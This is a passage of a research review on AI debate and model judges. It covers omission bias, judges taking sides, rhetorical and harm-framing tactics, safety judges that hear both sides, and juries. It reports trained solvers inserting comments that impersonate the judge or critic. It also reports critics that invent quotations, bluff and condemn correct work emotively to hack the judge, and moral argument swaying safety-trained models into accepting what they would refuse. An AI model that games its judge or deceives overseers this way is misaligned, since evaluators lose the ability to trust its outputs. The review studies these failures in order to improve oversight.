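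Reasoning before answering helps, though not always. It shrank Claude Sonnet 4.5's gap by 70 points and cut GPT-5.6-Luna's bias towards the affirmative verdict from 42 points to 22. When Lee and colleagues had their eight main models think step by step, the share of pairs in which the models chose inaction both times fell from 30% to 14%, while the share in which they chose action both times rose from 6% to 14%. The models no longer leaned towards inaction on average, but they still contradicted themselves. When they gave a tentative answer first and then argued against it, omission bias rose to 40%. This could be a problem for debate if a judge forms an opinion after the first speech and then explains away the rebuttal.

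Huang also let the models state their decisions in their own words, and had a second model record which side they had chosen. Recording models from two different families agreed on 99.3% of the responses, and the decisions mostly matched the ratings. So the models have fairly stable moral views despite their contradictions. A debate judge could also give its verdict in its own words and have a second model record it.

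The evidence above weakens the case for omission bias but does not refute it. When Cheung and colleagues reversed their questions, they still found preferences for both inaction and "no", though only in models that are now old. Lee and colleagues show that many newer models contradict themselves in a direction that fits either bias. Huang's results suggest that a preference for the word "no" is probably part of the explanation, at least for Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, a preference as strong as the one Huang measured should have produced "no" twice in far more than 18% of the deer-style pairs, so its strength must also depend on the prompt.

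### Models that take sides when they judge

A chatbot that tells users a moral question is debatable may not stay neutral as a judge. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) tested this with about 900 questions with two defensible answers, including moral dilemmas, political controversies, matters of taste and unsolved scientific problems. The five models tested, all now old, were Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o.

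Each model first answered the questions directly and could choose "debatable" or a similar option. It then judged short essays for and against, written by another copy of itself. Finally, it judged three-round debates between two copies of itself. The table compares each judging role with answering directly.

| Role | What counted as neutral | Neutrality compared with answering directly |
|---|---|---|
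| Judge comparing two essays | Calling a tie | Lower for all five models |
| Judge scoring each essay separately | Giving both the same score | Lower on controversies, taste and unsolved problems, mixed on moral dilemmas, higher on ambiguous language |
| Judge of a debate | Calling a tie | Lower almost everywhere, including on moral dilemmas |

The Llama models were the exceptions in debate. They became more neutral on ambiguous language, and the 8B model also became more neutral on social norms.

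However, a judge might pick a winner because one essay is better argued, while still considering the moral question open. The judges had instructions to consider qualities such as relevance and depth. The drop in neutrality would indicate a moral leaning only if the same side kept winning for reasons other than the quality of its case.

Radharapu and colleagues think judges stick to their own positions, because changing the debating models made little difference. But the figures they give for this only show how often judges declared ties. A judge could declare ties equally often with different debaters and still pick different winners.

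Their other results suggest that the arguments matter. When the researchers replaced the essays with single words such as "Yes" and "No", GPT-4o gave both sides very low scores and became extremely neutral. If it mainly rewarded a favourite position, it would probably still have preferred one side. The judges often settled moral dilemmas by asking which option saved more lives. A good judge would approach the screening programme the same way. But on political questions, the judges tended to rely on historical precedent, which usually favours the status quo.

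Models can also change their moral judgments after hearing from others. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), some models became more willing to break moral norms when they discussed dilemmas in groups. Safety-trained models' reactions to harm are not fixed either. Chua, Thai and colleagues (2026) report in *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* that moral argument has led such models to accept what they would otherwise refuse.

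### Who benefits in the screening debate

In the screening debate, the programme already exists, so A, who wants to keep it, is defending the status quo. A judge that prefers inaction will favour A whether A accuses B of letting patients die or B accuses A of injuring healthy people. If the debate were about starting a programme, A would be arguing for change, and the judge's preference would help B even though A could still accuse B of letting patients die.

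To include this in the simple model of the verdict, let c be the advantage of defending the status quo:

log-odds that A wins = merits + b × (A accuses − B accuses) + c × (A defends the status quo − B defends the status quo)

Like the accusation terms, the new terms are either 1 or 0. Suppose the two cases are equally strong and only one debater makes an accusation. The table shows how often the accuser wins when each bias is either 0 or 0.8.

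| The judge's biases | Accuser defends the status quo | Accuser argues for change |
|---|---|---|
| Accusations only (b = 0.8, c = 0) | 69% | 69% |
| Status quo only (b = 0, c = 0.8) | 69% | 31% |
| Both (b = 0.8, c = 0.8) | 83% | 50% |

The first column alone cannot distinguish a judge that is swayed by accusations from one that favors the status quo. The two would be easy to confuse in real debates, because the accuser is often defending the status quo by warning that a proposed change is dangerous. If accusers defended the status quo in 80% of debates and accusations had no effect on the judge, accusers would still win 61% of the time (0.8 × 69% + 0.2 × 31%).

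A researcher who tested only debates in which the accuser argues for change could make the opposite mistake. With both biases present, these accusers win exactly half the time, so the researcher might conclude that accusations don't work.

The direct experiment described earlier avoids most of this, because the status quo is the same with and without the accusation. It should still include both accusers who defend the status quo and accusers who want to change it, because an accusation might work by reminding the judge that change is risky. It would then have more effect when it comes from the side that opposes change.

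It can also be unclear which option counts as inaction. The health service does nothing new by keeping the programme, but doctors injure people by carrying it out. Ending it lets some patients die of a disease that nobody caused. A judge biased against changing course will favour keeping the programme, but one that treats harm from acting as worse than harm from not acting may favour ending it. Lee and colleagues measured the bias against changing course, since their scenarios asked whether to change what would otherwise happen.

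An experimenter could test whether a judge avoids changing course or avoids harm done by acting by telling it that the programme will lapse next month unless the service renews it, so that ending it requires no action. A judge that avoids changing course should then switch sides, while one that avoids harm done by acting should still favour ending the programme.

The habit of saying "no" needs a different check, because the debater it helps depends on how the question is worded. It helps A if the judge is asked "Should the health service end the screening programme?" and B if the judge is asked whether the service should keep it, even though the debate is the same. It could even protect the accused debater if the judge is asked whether ending the programme would be harmful. Asking the judge to name the winning debater avoids a yes-or-no verdict, but the experimenter would still need to swap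 the debaters' labels and their order in the prompt.

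## What happens in debates when rhetoric is rewarded

A judge's leanings do more damage if debaters can spot them and argue accordingly. Researchers have told debaters what a judge values, added rhetorical tactics to debates and trained debaters to win. Some of the trained debaters began using harsh or accusatory language without being asked to.

### Picking the side the judge will like

Before running their 2025 debates on moral dilemmas and contested opinions, Carro and colleagues identified each debater's views. They asked o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each of 300 questions five times and took a model's most common answer as its view. They then reworded the questions and dropped every question that any model answered inconsistently, which left 145.

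Next, a model read a description of the judge and chose a side to defend. The description always clashed with the model's own view. For example, a model that put duty ahead of revenge read that the judge was a vindictive person who favoured vigilante justice. The models often switched to the side the judge would like, but rarely switched without a description. So these models, all now old, adapted to their audience without being trained to win. A debater that knows its judge is a safety-trained model might likewise pick the side that sounds safer. The experiment doesn't show whether it would also describe the other side as dangerous, because the models chose only which side to defend, not how to argue.

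The experiment also could not show whether switching helped debaters win, because the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was instructed to be objective and had none of the values in the descriptions.

In one of the two debate formats, all four models were rated more persuasive when they defended what they believed. Each model argued both sides of every question, and Carro and colleagues rated its persuasiveness with Elo scores, the system used to rank chess players. The researchers take the result as support for the premise that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

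But the judge may have agreed with the debaters already. Claude 3.5 Haiku picked the same side of a question in about 85% of its verdicts, whichever models were arguing, and Carro and colleagues suspect that its prior beliefs played a large part. Models with similar training may well have similar moral views. If they do, a debater arguing for its own view was usually arguing for the judge's too. Dropping the questions on which models wavered probably made such agreement more common. On many questions, one side may also have had the better case. The researchers did not record the judge's opinions before the debates, so the data can't show which explanation is right.

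### Defending the side that sounds worse

Most debate experiments assign the sides, so one debater has to defend the position that sounds offensive. In the screening debate, B has to argue for ending the programme. A model with harmlessness training might do this badly, by hedging or conceding too much about the patients who would lose out. A would then win more often than the merits justify, even if the judge ignored accusations.

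There is some evidence that models don't argue badly for positions they reject. Carro and colleagues gave GPT-5-chat pairs of arguments on the same question, both written by the same model, with one supporting that model's own view and the other opposing it. GPT-5-chat tended to rate the opposing argument as clearer, more relevant and better supported, but also as more attacking. If those ratings are right, the handicap comes mainly from the judge's opinions rather than from debaters arguing half-heartedly. That would be worse for debate, because a developer can retrain a reluctant debater, but the improved debater would still face the same judge. However, GPT-5-chat rated single arguments taken out of their debates, and it may have mistaken elaborate arguments for good ones.

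The 145 questions also covered many kinds of views, and the results aren't reported separately for positions that sound harmful. A model might argue fluently against its own opinion about a broken promise but hold back when asked to defend letting people die.

Carro and colleagues (2026) required their debaters to keep to one consistent line of reasoning because they worried that models trained to be truthful would otherwise drift towards a shared position. A debater trained to be harmless could drift in the same way. For example, B might end up recommending a smaller screening programme, which sounds kinder but is not the position B is supposed to defend.

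A handicap of this kind is easy to mistake for the effect of harm framing. Suppose the two cases are equally strong, the judge ignores accusations, and B's reluctance lowers its log-odds of winning by 0.4. A then wins 60% of the debates. If A also calls B's plan deadly in most of them, the accusation will seem to have helped it win. Adding the accusation to a finished debate and comparing the verdicts with and without it avoids this confusion, because B's speeches are equally reluctant in both versions.

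### How much rhetoric is worth

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* measured the effect of rhetoric by changing one side of a finished debate. The debates concerned four detective stories with known culprits. One debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Each set the scene, made its argument and gave a rebuttal. The researchers then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal to use one of four rhetorical tactics, such as jargon or a logical fallacy. Human judges read the debates and gave their verdicts.

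The average shift towards the side using the tactic was 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for individual tactics range from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for long-windedness, but none is statistically significant, because only a fraction of the participants saw each tactic. The data therefore support the claim that this general kind of rhetoric sways people, but not a ranking of the tactics.

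The experiment probably overstates how well the tactics would work against an alert opponent. The other debater's speeches were unchanged from the plain version, so nobody pointed out the fallacy or explained the jargon. But the experiment may also understate what rhetoric can do, because the researchers left out stories about serious crimes to spare the participants discomfort, and this removed the most alarming material.

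People who noticed the manipulation seemed to resist it. The 88 participants who correctly identified the biased side had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But they identified it after giving their verdict, and rejecting a debater's case may make people more likely to call that debater biased.

Accuracy varied more with speaking order than with any of the tactics. Participants were right 63% of the time when the debater with the true answer spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. That would be the opposite of Claude 3.5 Haiku's preference for the second speaker. But each story always used the same order, and the truthful debater spoke first in two of the four, so those two stories may just have been easier.

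The best evidence on how model judges respond to emotional appeals suggests that some of these appeals are weak. Hwang and colleagues added seven kinds of persuasive lines to wrong mathematics solutions. Across four of their judges and six sets of problems, or 24 cases in all, they counted how often each kind raised the average score.

| Kind of appeal | Cases in which scores rose | Average rise in those cases |
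|---|---|---|
| Consistency with the judge's past verdicts | 22 of 24 | 3.55% |
| Expert authority | 18 of 24 | 2.49% |
| Returning a favour | 23 of 24 | 2.34% |
| The judge's identity | 20 of 24 | 2.33% |
| Majority opinion | 11 of 24 | 1.41% |
| Flattery | 16 of 24 | 1.21% |
| Pity | 7 of 24 | 0.89% |

Appeals to pity even lowered the average score that one judge, Qwen2.5-72B, gave on each of the six sets. "Let patients die" also appeals to pity, but for the patients. Hwang and colleagues instead sought sympathy for whoever had solved the problem. Their lines included an admission that the solution might have flaws, which is a good reason to mark it down.

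The appeal to identity may be a better guide to harm framing. Debaters who used it told the judge that a model built to value logic and accuracy would naturally agree with the solution. A debater could similarly tell a safety-trained judge that a model built to avoid harm could not support the opponent's plan. This would target the judge's safety training, but nobody seems to have tried it. All of the judge models in the study are now old.

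Rhetoric does not always persuade people, and hearing an opponent seems to help them resist it. In the 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, the human judges who became more accurate had each read a debate. Other participants questioned a single model that argued for one answer without an opponent, and their accuracy barely changed (51.3% to 48.8%). The debates may also have improved people's accuracy on related questions that the debaters had not discussed, but the rise from 50.6% to 58.4% was not significant.

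The model judges, which included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash and several small open models, showed no comparable gain in most settings. Here too, the debaters argued about facts and had not been trained to win, so the study can't show whether an opponent protects a judge from a tactic that debaters have practised.

### What critics learn when they are paid to win

Debaters trained with rewards can find tactics that no researcher thought to put in a prompt. An early training experiment gave little cause for concern. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), small debaters practised against copies of themselves on questions about a text, with a judge of roughly GPT-4's ability. After this practice, the debater won 82.5% of its debates against its earlier version, and debaters quoted more evidence from the text as they improved.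 But explicit refutation did not yet seem to influence the judge. If that were still true, a debater would gain little by answering an accusation. Both the debaters and the judge are much less capable than current models, though.

Kenton and colleagues used much more capable models and found that training a critic alongside a solver can stop the solver from deceiving the judge. When the solver trained alone, it began to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, and nearly all of its solutions contained them by 60% of the way through training. When a critic trained with it, such comments did not appear late in training, and the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% when it trained alone and 77.3% when it trained on the answer key, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap (2.1 of 4.7 points).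 The bigger benefit was that accuracy stayed near its peak instead of falling as training continued.

This worked only with a limit on the critic's length. In preliminary runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour long texts. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words prevented this. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive, using bold type and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated, but the solver's accuracy did not fall. Kenton and colleagues think that hacking the judge is probably the default result of debate training unless something restrains the players.

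A word limit would do little to prevent harm framing, since "My opponent's plan would let innocent patients die" fits within any of these limits. A tight limit might even favour the accuser, because it takes more words to explain why a policy that leads to some deaths may still be better. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge a similar drawback in mathematics, where the limit can keep a critic from explaining a subtle error.

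In training, the debaters learned to use some accusatory language against each other, even though they were debating mathematics, where no answer is dangerous or cruel. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its verdict to under 50 words. The critic then relied mostly on bluffing. It invented quotations, falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and wrote in capitals. When the researchers added a third speech so that the solver could reply, the solver also used capitals and accused the critic. However, the debaters accused each other only of bad work or bad conduct, and the researchers did not measure whether the accusatory tone itself won votes.

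The third speech also made the weakened judge more reliable. The solver then became nearly as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and no third speech. This is mild evidence that rebuttal can limit the damage from bluffing, but an invented quotation is easier to expose than a label such as "monstrous".

Telling the critic to be fair made no lasting difference. One prompt described an "Honest Broker" whose duty was to confirm correct solutions, while another asked for the strongest evidence against the solver. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, when both prompts produced the same adversarial, nitpicking behaviour. Reward might also weaken the reluctance to counterattack that Gajewska and colleagues attribute to safety training, although a trained habit may be harder to override than an instruction in a prompt.

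A tactic like harm framing may also be quick to learn. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of their problems, the solver's gains in persuading the judge carried over to new problems better than its gains in mathematics. They suggest that the judge may make similar errors across problems, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. Accusations of harm are at least as reusable, since a debater can claim that almost any policy will make people suffer.

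Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment in which judge hacking got worse during training. In that experiment, Qwen3-30B-A3B played both solver and critic, and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B was the judge. The solver's accuracy rose, but the judge rejected more and more correct solutions because the critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong, emotive language. In a version with more speeches, the critic began by agreeing that a solution was correct, then denounced it in the final speech, when the solver could no longer reply. Judge hacking also got worse with a stronger judge, but more slowly.

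This is the closest any training experiment has come to harm framing. The critic won by condemning the solver's work in emotional terms without finding a real mistake, and it learned this tactic from reward alone. But the critic called the solutions inadequate, not harmful, and there is no evidence that the judge's safety training made it rule for the critic. The published results are also preliminary and come from one set of runs.

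Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference to how hard the problems were. The debaters in the concurrent experiment could already solve most of their problems, so they had less to gain from better mathematics. The lack of a tight word limit and the weaker judge may also matter. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

### Why a solver can improve while its judge gets worse

The solver got better even though the judge became less reliable, probably because the training compared several solutions to the same problem and reinforced the ones that did better than average. If the critic's denunciations lower the scores of all solutions about equally, a correct solution still scores higher than an incorrect one.

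Accusations of harm would hurt some answers more than others. Suppose a model recommends a policy on the screening programme, a critic attacks the recommendation, and the judge accepts or rejects it. Suppose ending the programme is the better policy, so without any accusation the judge would accept a recommendation to end it with log-odds of 0.5 and a recommendation to keep it with log-odds of −0.2.

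| Effect of the critic's accusation | Judge accepts "end it" | Judge accepts "keep it" |
|---|---|---|
| No accusation | 62% | 45% |
| Lowers both by 1.2 | 33% | 20% |
| Lowers "end it" by 1.2 and "keep it" by 0.3 | 33% | 38% |

If the accusation does equal damage to both policies, the model still earns more reward by recommending the better one, even though the judge now rejects it two times out of three. If the accusation does less damage to the policy that sounds kinder, the model earns more by recommending that one. Training would then teach the model to give whichever answer is hardest to call harmful, even if the model never made an accusation itself. The rising accuracy in the mathematics experiments is therefore only weakly reassuring about moral questions.

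*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate without training helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checks the critic's position instead of summarising it as testimony. Under these conditions, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found improvements on code, logic and mathematics with fairly recent pairs of models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 debating and Claude Opus 4.5 judging. If the debate supplied the figures, a judge could also check a claim about how many patients would die. But it can't check a label such as "harmful", so it risks repeating the label in its summary and counting it against the accused side.

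### Safety judges that hear both sides

Some developers assign one model to argue that a chatbot's reply is harmful and another to defend it, and a judge then decides whether the reply is safe. If judges tended to believe whoever talks about harm, these systems should raise more false alarms (harmless texts judged unsafe) than a judge working alone.

Judges working alone already raise many false alarms. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), general-purpose models flagged 32.9% of harmless items on average. Four dedicated moderation models had lower rates, but some missed many harmful items. Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of them and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%.

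*CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that hear both sides with judges that work alone. In its system, an "attacker" model argues that a reply breaks the rules or could lead to real harm. A "defender" model responds, for instance by arguing that the information is freely available or would be very difficult to act on. Both base their arguments on passages the system retrieves from written safety policies. The judge then scores the threat from 1 to 3 for rule-breaking and from 1 to 3 for practical danger, and labels the reply unsafe if the total is 5 or 6.

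The table compares this with single judges built on the same two models. The false-alarm rates come from replies that three people had labelled by hand, covering nine kinds of attack on chatbots. The accuracy figures come from a sample of XSTest, the over-refusal test described earlier.

| Judge | False alarms, Llama-3-70B | False alarms, GPT-OSS-20B | XSTest accuracy, Llama-3-70B | XSTest accuracy, GPT-OSS-20B |
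|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, simple prompt | 29.7% | 22.8% | 84% | 98% |
| Alone, prompt that asks for reasoning | 21.0% | 21.0% | 96% | 91% |
| Attacker and defender, one round | 6.3% | 10.9% | 98% | 94% |
| Attacker and defender, two rounds | 5.7% | 11.5% | 98% | 97% |

False alarms fell sharply on the hand-labelled replies, even though the judge had just read a model's argument that each reply was dangerous. The only contrary evidence is from XSTest, where GPT-OSS-20B with a simple prompt did one to four points better alone than with an attacker and defender. That is a small difference on 180 items, and the judge that reasoned alone did worse than either setup.

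The debate may not explain the improvement, because the judges working alone lacked the debaters' policy documents, one of which was the policy that the human labellers followed. When Suleymanov and colleagues gave the debating models only that policy, Llama-3-70B was less accurate than a judge without debate or document lookup on three of four test sets, while GPT-OSS-20B was more accurate on three of four. Adding a second policy improved the results on most sets. So the written rules probably explain much of the improvement. Still, the attacker's accusations did not cause many false alarms.

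In *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate*, Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025) varied the number of debate rounds and measured how well a judge built on Qwen3-14B agreed with human labels. They used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.57 without debate, 0.70 after one round, 0.73 after three and 0.72 after five. Kappa does not distinguish false alarms from missed harm, so false alarms could have risen while misses fell by more.

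The system also passes clear refusals as safe before any debate starts. In short replies, it detects them by looking for words such as "sorry" and "cannot". This is a sensible way to save money, but it means that the critic never argues that a plain refusal is dangerous, so the judge doesn't have to assess some of the accusations that would be most obviously unfair.

In *Aetheria* (2025), which judges combinations of text and images, a "Loose Debater" defends the content by supplying context. A second round of debate raised precision, the share of flagged items that were harmful, from 0.820 to 0.828. A third round lowered the share of harmful items that the system caught. That is closer to under-refusal than to the over-refusal that *Aetheria* suggests too much scrutiny may cause.

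None of these systems supports the simple hypothesis that a judge sides with whoever mentions harm. They are less informative about the tactic itself, because the judge was asked whether a text is harmful, so the accusation was on topic and the judge had instructions for assessing it. A defender could also always reply. Most importantly, the attackers were prompted and were not rewarded for winning. The critic in the mathematics experiments was also fairly harmless at first, and often conceded until it was trained with rewards not to. A next step would be to reward *CourtGuard*'s attacker for every "unsafe" verdict and then count the false alarms on replies that people had labelled safe.

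## Whether instructions, juries and debate rules help

The critics in the mathematics experiments were asked to be fair, but they did not stay fair once training rewarded them for winning. A defence against harm framing therefore probably has to change the judge or the debate rules. Nobody appears to have tested such a defence against accusations of harm, but researchers have tried several on related problems.

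### Giving the judge a new definition of harm

An instruction can correct a judge's bias only if the judge follows it when it conflicts with training. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested this on 13 judges, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three specialised safety models. Each judge read a user's request and a written safety policy, and labelled the request safe or unsafe. The researchers then changed the policy but not the requests, and measured what they call steerability:

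steerability = number of verdicts that change under the new policy / number of requests

One new policy classified any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another was so strict that it classified asking where to find resources on self-harm as unsafe. On a test set in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts on average, when the new policies required changing more than 15%. Changing more verdicts would not prove that a judge had understood the policy, since verdicts can change in the wrong direction. Accuracy also fell by up to 15 percentage points.

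Removing the original policy barely changed the judges' accuracy. They seem to have been applying an idea of safety from their training, which happened to agree with that policy.

Alloula and colleagues tested whether the judges were just bad at following instructions by renaming "safe" and "unsafe" as classes 1 and 2 and removing every mention of safety. The categories were otherwise the same. Steerability more than doubled, though the judges still changed too few verdicts. The judges could evidently follow much more of the policy when it did not appear to be about safety.

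Another policy made ball sports the only unsafe topic. Most judges applied it perfectly, but the Claude models and Tiny Aya misjudged 15% to 45% of the dangerous requests that had nothing to do with sport. A judge of a factual debate has a similar task, because it must answer a simple question and ignore irrelevant talk of harm.

However, these judges had to choose between the words "safe" and "unsafe", and a dangerous request naturally suggests the second. A debate judge names a debater, which is more like choosing between classes 1 and 2, so the judge may be easier to steer. The accusation would still contain loaded words. Another model could restate each speech in neutral terms before the judge reads it, removing "monstrous" but keeping any claim about deaths. This is untested, and the rewriting model might have the same bias as the judge.

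### When the wording of the instructions matters

A judge can also react to rewording that doesn't change what its instructions mean. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) gave judges a safety policy and records of AI agents' actions, then reworded the policy. Three people checked that the new wording kept the same prohibitions, exceptions and thresholds. Like Lukassen and colleagues, Weng and colleagues subtracted the changes in judgments that came from repetition alone.

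Moving the policy's exceptions to the front changed 9.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts beyond this baseline, 6.6% of Gemini 3 Flash's and 6.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. Rearranging the sentences changed more of Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts (10.4%). GPT-5.4-mini changed many verdicts too, but nearly as many changed when the policy stayed the same.

The most capable judge in the study, GPT-5.6-sol, changed its verdicts no more often after rewording than after simple repetition. Weng and colleagues still rate it as fragile, partly because 31% of its changed verdicts were on cases that people found clear. But those changes may reflect its normal inconsistency, so they are weak evidence that wording misled it. Sensitivity to wording may be declining as models improve, though one model can't establish a trend.

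Weng and colleagues also added irrelevant material to the policy, such as version numbers and review committee notes, and between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts changed, mostly from safe to unsafe. The official-looking details may have made the policy seem stricter. Adding a page of rules about harm claims to a debate judge's prompt could backfire in the same way, by making the judge more alert to harm.

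### A prompt that worked

Zhou and colleagues found that a better prompt can sometimes fix most of a problem with an AI judge. Placing a token refusal in front of harmful replies changed 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts under a general grading prompt, but 1.7% under a shorter prompt that asked only about actionable harmful content.

The general prompt already included an instruction to grade content and not tone, and a warning that a reply is still unsafe if it starts with a refusal and then supplies the harmful details. So one sensible instruction can fail where another works. The two prompts differ in several ways, so the comparison does not show why.

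The better prompt also did not help with refusals made to sound dangerous, which are closer to harm framing. GPT-4o-mini's error rates for the three alarming additions went from 0.4% to 2.3%, from 0.8% to 1.5%, and from 1.9% to 1.1%. These rates were already low, so there was little to fix. Still, a prompt that corrects a judge's leniency won't necessarily keep it from being too harsh.

### Why the same kind of instruction can work or fail

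These results seem hard to reconcile. Alloula and colleagues found that judges mostly ignored new policies, while Weng and colleagues found that judges changed 32% to 71% of their verdicts when a strict policy became a lenient one. Nearly all of those changes were in the right direction.

The likely explanation is that judges differ in how sure they are before they read the instruction. Suppose an instruction lowers the log-odds of an "unsafe" verdict by 2. If the log-odds started at 0.5, the chance of that verdict falls from 62% to 18%. If they started at 6, it falls only from 99.8% to 98%, so the instruction appears to do nothing.

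Alloula and colleagues asked judges to reverse views that safety training had probably made very firm, such as the view that self-harm is a dangerous topic. Weng and colleagues changed how serious a violation had to be to count, and they deliberately included many ambiguous cases, where even a meaningless rewording can change the verdict. The successful prompt in the study by Zhou and colleagues asked the judge to find actionable harmful content, which safety training had already taught it to recognise, so the judge did not have to change its views.

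This explanation does not account for every verdict that changed after rewording. Some were on cases that people found clear, so either the judges must have been less sure than the people were, or the wording must have had a large effect.

If the explanation is broadly right, telling a judge to disregard labels such as "monstrous" should help most in close debates, where an accusation is most likely to decide the outcome, and least when the judge is already convinced that a position is dangerous. The direct experiment described earlier could test this by measuring b with and without the instruction. It would also need to check that the judge still responds to true and relevant harm claims.

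Another option is to tell the judge what to look for instead of what to ignore. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, human judges who based their decision on inconsistencies in the debate sided with the biased debater in 2 of 8 cases, compared with 119 of 188 for the other judges. Eight people are too few to rely on, and they may have been more careful readers. But asking a judge to list contradictions before it decides would be easy to try.

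### What a jury can correct

Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes. The token refusal that often fooled GPT-4o-mini fooled Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen-Plus and DeepSeek-Chat at most 3.5% of the time, so a majority vote of all four would usually have been right. Rewording a policy also changed different models' verdicts on different cases. In every pair of judges that Weng and colleagues compared, both changed their verdicts on fewer than a fifth of the cases where at least one did.

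Asking the same judge several times is much less useful. Zhou and colleagues took the majority of three verdicts from GPT-4o-mini, and the token refusal still fooled it 18.2% of the time.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tried three juries in their study of safety judges. One contained the larger model from each of five families, and another contained the smaller model from each. The third had only Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, which the researchers chose partly because two of them had opposite biases about the order of the replies. The third jury was the least biased and much less biased than a typical single judge, but apologies and the order of the replies still affected its verdicts.

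The choice of jurors helps explain why the effect of apologies survived. The order of the replies moved Llama 3 70B by 18 points in one direction and Claude 3 Sonnet by 16 points in the other, so those biases could partly cancel. An apology moved all three jurors in the same direction, by 1 to 6 points, so no juror offset the others.

### Why a shared bias survives a vote

In the screening example, A has the weaker case and wins 27% of debates that contain no accusation. The table shows how often A wins when nine judges with the same b vote independently and the majority decides.

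| | One judge | Majority of nine |
|---|---|---|
| No accusation | 27% | 7% |
| Accusation, b = 0.35 | 34% | 16% |
| Accusation, b = 1.2 | 55% | 62% |

A jury is much better than a single judge if the bias is small, because most jurors still favour the better case. It is worse if the bias is large enough for most jurors to favour the weaker case, because voting removes the random errors that would sometimes have let the better case win. Adding jurors strengthens both effects.

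The table is also too optimistic about the first two rows, because real models tend to be wrong on the same questions. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth:

effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. At that correlation, no number of judges would be equivalent to more than about 2.6 independent ones.

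The panel of nine models was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, while nine independent judges of the same ability should have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. In about half of these shared mistakes, the models reported a contradiction where people saw none. The models therefore shared a bias, and harmlessness training could create a similar problem with claims of harm. However, people also disagreed about many of the questions, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings.

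Smarter ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges. Other studies found similar results on other tasks. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten open-weight judges were worth 3.5 independent ones, and that neither model family nor prompt style fully explained their shared errors. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the correlation between repeated votes from Qwen3 models was around 0.95 on one test. At that correlation, nine votes are worth barely more than one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested three ways of combining judges on seven sets of tasks, and none clearly beat the best single judge on any set.

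None of these studies measured reactions to accusations. Most leading developers train their models to avoid harm, which is a reason to expect the models to share a bias. But Cao and colleagues found that judges who agree about which reply is more harmful can still weight harm very differently. A developer could measure b for each candidate juror and choose jurors with opposite biases, but this works only if some capable judges penalise accusers.

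### Votes and discussions after a debate

Carro and colleagues tested juries on the debates about science and technology in their 2026 study. When they weighted each vote in the human juries by the voter's confidence, the juries' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Much of this rise came from the debate itself, since individual judges also improved. Weighting by confidence made sense for these judges because those who were most confident after a debate were right more often.

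Panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 did not gain significantly from the debate with the same method (52.5% to 55.3%), and panels of seven did not improve either. The experiment was a hard test for voting because the researchers had given each copy a true or false general belief about the topic, and half the panels had a majority with the false one. Those panels could reach the right answer only if the debate changed some jurors' minds, which it seldom did. A jury of models that all started by believing one side of a moral debate was dangerous would face the same problem.

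Letting jurors discuss the debate made their judgments worse when they were all copies of one model. In panels of three, jurors in the minority were about three times as likely to change their answer as those in the majority. Minority jurors who started out right also gave up their answer more often (25.8%) than those who started out wrong corrected theirs (17.7%). Accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% when three copies had to agree.

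Discussion did help seven-member panels that mixed models from three developers, raising their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. But Carro and colleagues also gave these jurors varied personas, so the improvement may not come from mixing models. They did not test voting by mixed panels, the kind of jury most likely to weaken a bias that only some models have.

### Rules for harm claims

Debate rules could guarantee a reply to a debater accused of being harmful, require the accuser to state who would be harmed and how, or have the judge rule on harm claims before considering the main question. None of these rules has been tested on debaters who call their opponents harmful.

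A simple ban on new harm claims in the last speech could guarantee a chance to reply. The best evidence for this rule comes from Kenton and colleagues, who found that a third speech made a weakened judge more reliable. In preliminary experiments, the extra speech didn't help the normal judge because it was already reliable. The rule may therefore help mainly with judges that are easy to sway.

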